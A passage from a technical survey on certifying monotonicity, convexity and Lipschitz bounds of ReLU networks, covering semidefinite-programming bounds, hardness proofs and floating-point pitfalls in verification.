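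Plots of individual inputs can also miss violations because they cover only a few lines through the input space. In one case from COMPAS, raising any of the four monotone inputs alone never lowered the network's output, but changing several together did.

Networks trained without a monotonicity requirement can violate monotonicity at many points. Sivaraman and colleagues looked for violations around each test point by changing only the features that should be monotone. They found violations for 1.4% to 98.9% of the points, depending on the data set and the features. Retraining on these counterexamples reduced their number by 62% on average, but usually did not eliminate them.

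*A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) also warns that we can expect a penalty to work only near the points where training applied it. Its method certifies the network after training. A Lipschitz bound on the slope can extend a check at one point to the surrounding region. If the slope is 0.3 at some point and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it stays positive within a distance of 0.15. Enough such regions can cover the whole set of inputs.

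### Checking convexity

To check that the slope never falls across a fold, Gagneux and colleagues examine one unit at a time. Wherever only that unit switches on, they add up the products of the weights along all active paths from it to the output. These sums are the changes in slope from the earlier example, and none of them may be negative.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but the method doesn't need to list them. It keeps the on-off pattern fixed, removes the biases and gives the later part of the network an input of 1 at the chosen unit. The output is the required sum.

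The number of places to check is a harder problem, because the number of affine pieces can grow like $n^{Ld}$ for networks with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units and $d$ inputs. Gagneux and colleagues tested their method on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of two to seven units. The algorithm they use to find the pieces can process networks of up to ten layers, with hundreds of units each, in a few seconds, even when there are millions of pieces.

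*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a test for convexity in networks with one hidden layer that is fast for any number of inputs. It groups the units that fold along the same line or plane and checks whether each group's total change in slope is non-negative.

### Lipschitz bounds from semidefinite programming

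As shown earlier, the product of the layers' constants is twice the Lipschitz constant of $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A method that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019 gives the exact value. Suppose that the input changes by $\Delta$ and the outputs of the two units change by $p$ and $q$. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and at most as far, so

$$p^2\le p\Delta,\qquad q^2\le-q\Delta .$$

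Adding twice each inequality gives a bound on the change in the network's output:

$$(p+q)^2=2p^2+2q^2-(p-q)^2\le2(p-q)\Delta-(p-q)^2\le\Delta^2 .$$

The last step holds because $\Delta^2-2(p-q)\Delta+(p-q)^2$ is a square. The output therefore changes by at most $|\Delta|$, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

For larger networks, solving a *semidefinite program* gives the best multipliers for such inequalities. Standard software can solve this type of optimization problem over matrices efficiently at moderate sizes. For 20 stacked copies of the network for $|x|$, the inequalities again give a bound of 1, while the product of the layer bounds is about a million.

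The result is always a valid upper bound in exact arithmetic, but it can be too high. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is always 0, the method gives a bound of 1. Its inequalities allow two units with the same input to respond differently, much as interval propagation treats the two copies of $x$ in $x-x$ as if they could take different values.

The program also gets slower as the number of units grows. Splitting a deep network into blocks and multiplying the blocks' bounds, as Fazlyab and colleagues propose, saves time but loses some precision. Successors such as ECLipsE solve a smaller program for each layer in turn.

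### Why exact checks are hard

As noted earlier, ReLU networks can encode logical formulas. Such a network can compute a function $g$ with values between 0 and 1. If the formula has no solution, $g$ is 0 everywhere. If it has one, $g$ also reaches 1. An exact check of any of the three properties would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution:

| Question | Formula has no solution | Formula has a solution |
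|---|---|---|
| Is $g$ convex? | yes | no, because it is bounded but not constant |
| What is the Lipschitz constant of $g$? | 0 | more than 0 |
| Is $\mathrm{ReLU}(g(z)-t)$ non-decreasing in $t$ between 0 and 1? | yes, it is always 0 | no, it falls from 1 to 0 at a solution |

The last row comes from *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), which proves that checking monotonicity is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Earlier work on rules extracted from networks had already shown this, but the new proof needs only ReLU units. Checking whether outputs stay within given limits is equally hard.

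The row on Lipschitz constants shows that even a rough estimate is hard to compute, because an estimate within any fixed factor of the true value would distinguish 0 from a positive number. Froese and colleagues report that making this distinction is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. For networks with one hidden layer, Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant in Euclidean distance is NP-hard.

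These proofs use formulas with many variables, and so networks with many inputs. Froese and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even with few inputs. They start from a graph whose nodes are divided into $k$ groups and ask whether one can choose a node from each group so that all the chosen nodes are connected to each other. Their network has $k$ inputs, each of which selects a node by its code number. The codes come from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which every pair has a different sum. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of nodes, and a narrow spike made of three ReLU units can test whether that pair is connected. Each valid node and each connected pair adds at most 1 to the network's output, so the output can reach the maximum of $k+\tfrac12k(k-1)$ only if a suitable choice exists.

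Under a standard assumption about how hard logical formulas are to solve, no method is then much faster in general than listing all the affine pieces. A network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units can have about 19 trillion pieces. Depth alone can also make the problem hard, since deciding whether a network with a single input ever gives a positive output is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited.

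### When convex or monotone layers make a check easier

For an input-convex network with one hidden layer and output weights of 1, the Lipschitz constant has a simple description. It is the largest size of any sum of the units' weight vectors, where the sum can include any selection of units. The difficulty depends on how one measures distance, as Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*. The table uses three units with the weight vectors $(3,1)$, $(-2,2)$ and $(1,-3)$:

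| Distance between inputs | Size of a sum of weight vectors | Constant in the example | How hard it is to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes in all coordinates | largest coordinate, ignoring signs | 4 | polynomial |
| Largest change in any coordinate | sum of the coordinates, ignoring signs | 6 | fast if there are few inputs |
| Euclidean | Euclidean length | $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$ | slow even for moderately few inputs |

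In all three cases, the best selection is the first and third units, whose weight vectors sum to $(4,-2)$. In the first case, an algorithm can treat each coordinate separately and add either all its positive entries or all its negative ones. In the second, it can try all $2^d$ sign combinations for $d$ coordinates. Nothing comparable works for Euclidean length, because the best choice in one coordinate depends on all the others.

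Das and colleagues prove that, under the same standard assumption, listing the possible sums is essentially optimal for the Euclidean case, where the best known algorithms take roughly $n^{d-1}$ steps for $n$ units. Several groups solved this open problem independently in 2026, and a system of AI agents also found a proof. Approximating the answer to within any chosen percentage is still feasible when there are few inputs.

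Convex layers therefore make some checks easier, but not all. Without the convexity restriction, even the first two constants in the table are NP-hard to compute. Monotone layers can also make checks easier. For example, in the safety checks by Alavi and colleagues described earlier, competing methods either failed to converge or ran out of memory.

### Proofs that fail in floating-point arithmetic

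A correct proof about a network can be false for the program that runs it. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2^{24})-2^{24}$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, the result is $x$, so a verifier can prove that the output is at least $\tfrac12$ whenever $x$ is. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above $2^{24}$ are 2 apart. The sum therefore rounds to $2^{24}$, and the program always outputs 0.

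Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that such errors can undermine published verification methods. They adjusted the brightness of images until a verifier barely certified the classifier's answer, then found changes within the certified distance that altered the answer when ordinary software ran the network. They also built networks for which a second kind of verifier, based on approximate bounds, gave false guarantees. Murray's counterexamples, described earlier, revealed the same problem in a formally verified certifier.

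Interval propagation can account for rounding if it performs the same operations in the same order as the program, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If the program adds numbers in a different order, the result may not hold. Accounting for rounding makes exact checks harder. Wurm cites a proof that verifying networks in finite-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for some kinds of requirements, which probably makes it harder than any problem in NP.

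Hardware faults and imprecise analog chips can change a network's weights. Wurm proves that this makes verification hard even for networks of linear layers. When the weights are known, the layers can be multiplied into one matrix, and the usual verification questions can be answered in polynomial time. If each weight can vary within a small range, the output depends on products of unknown weights from successive layers. Deciding whether some permitted weights lead to a forbidden output is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.
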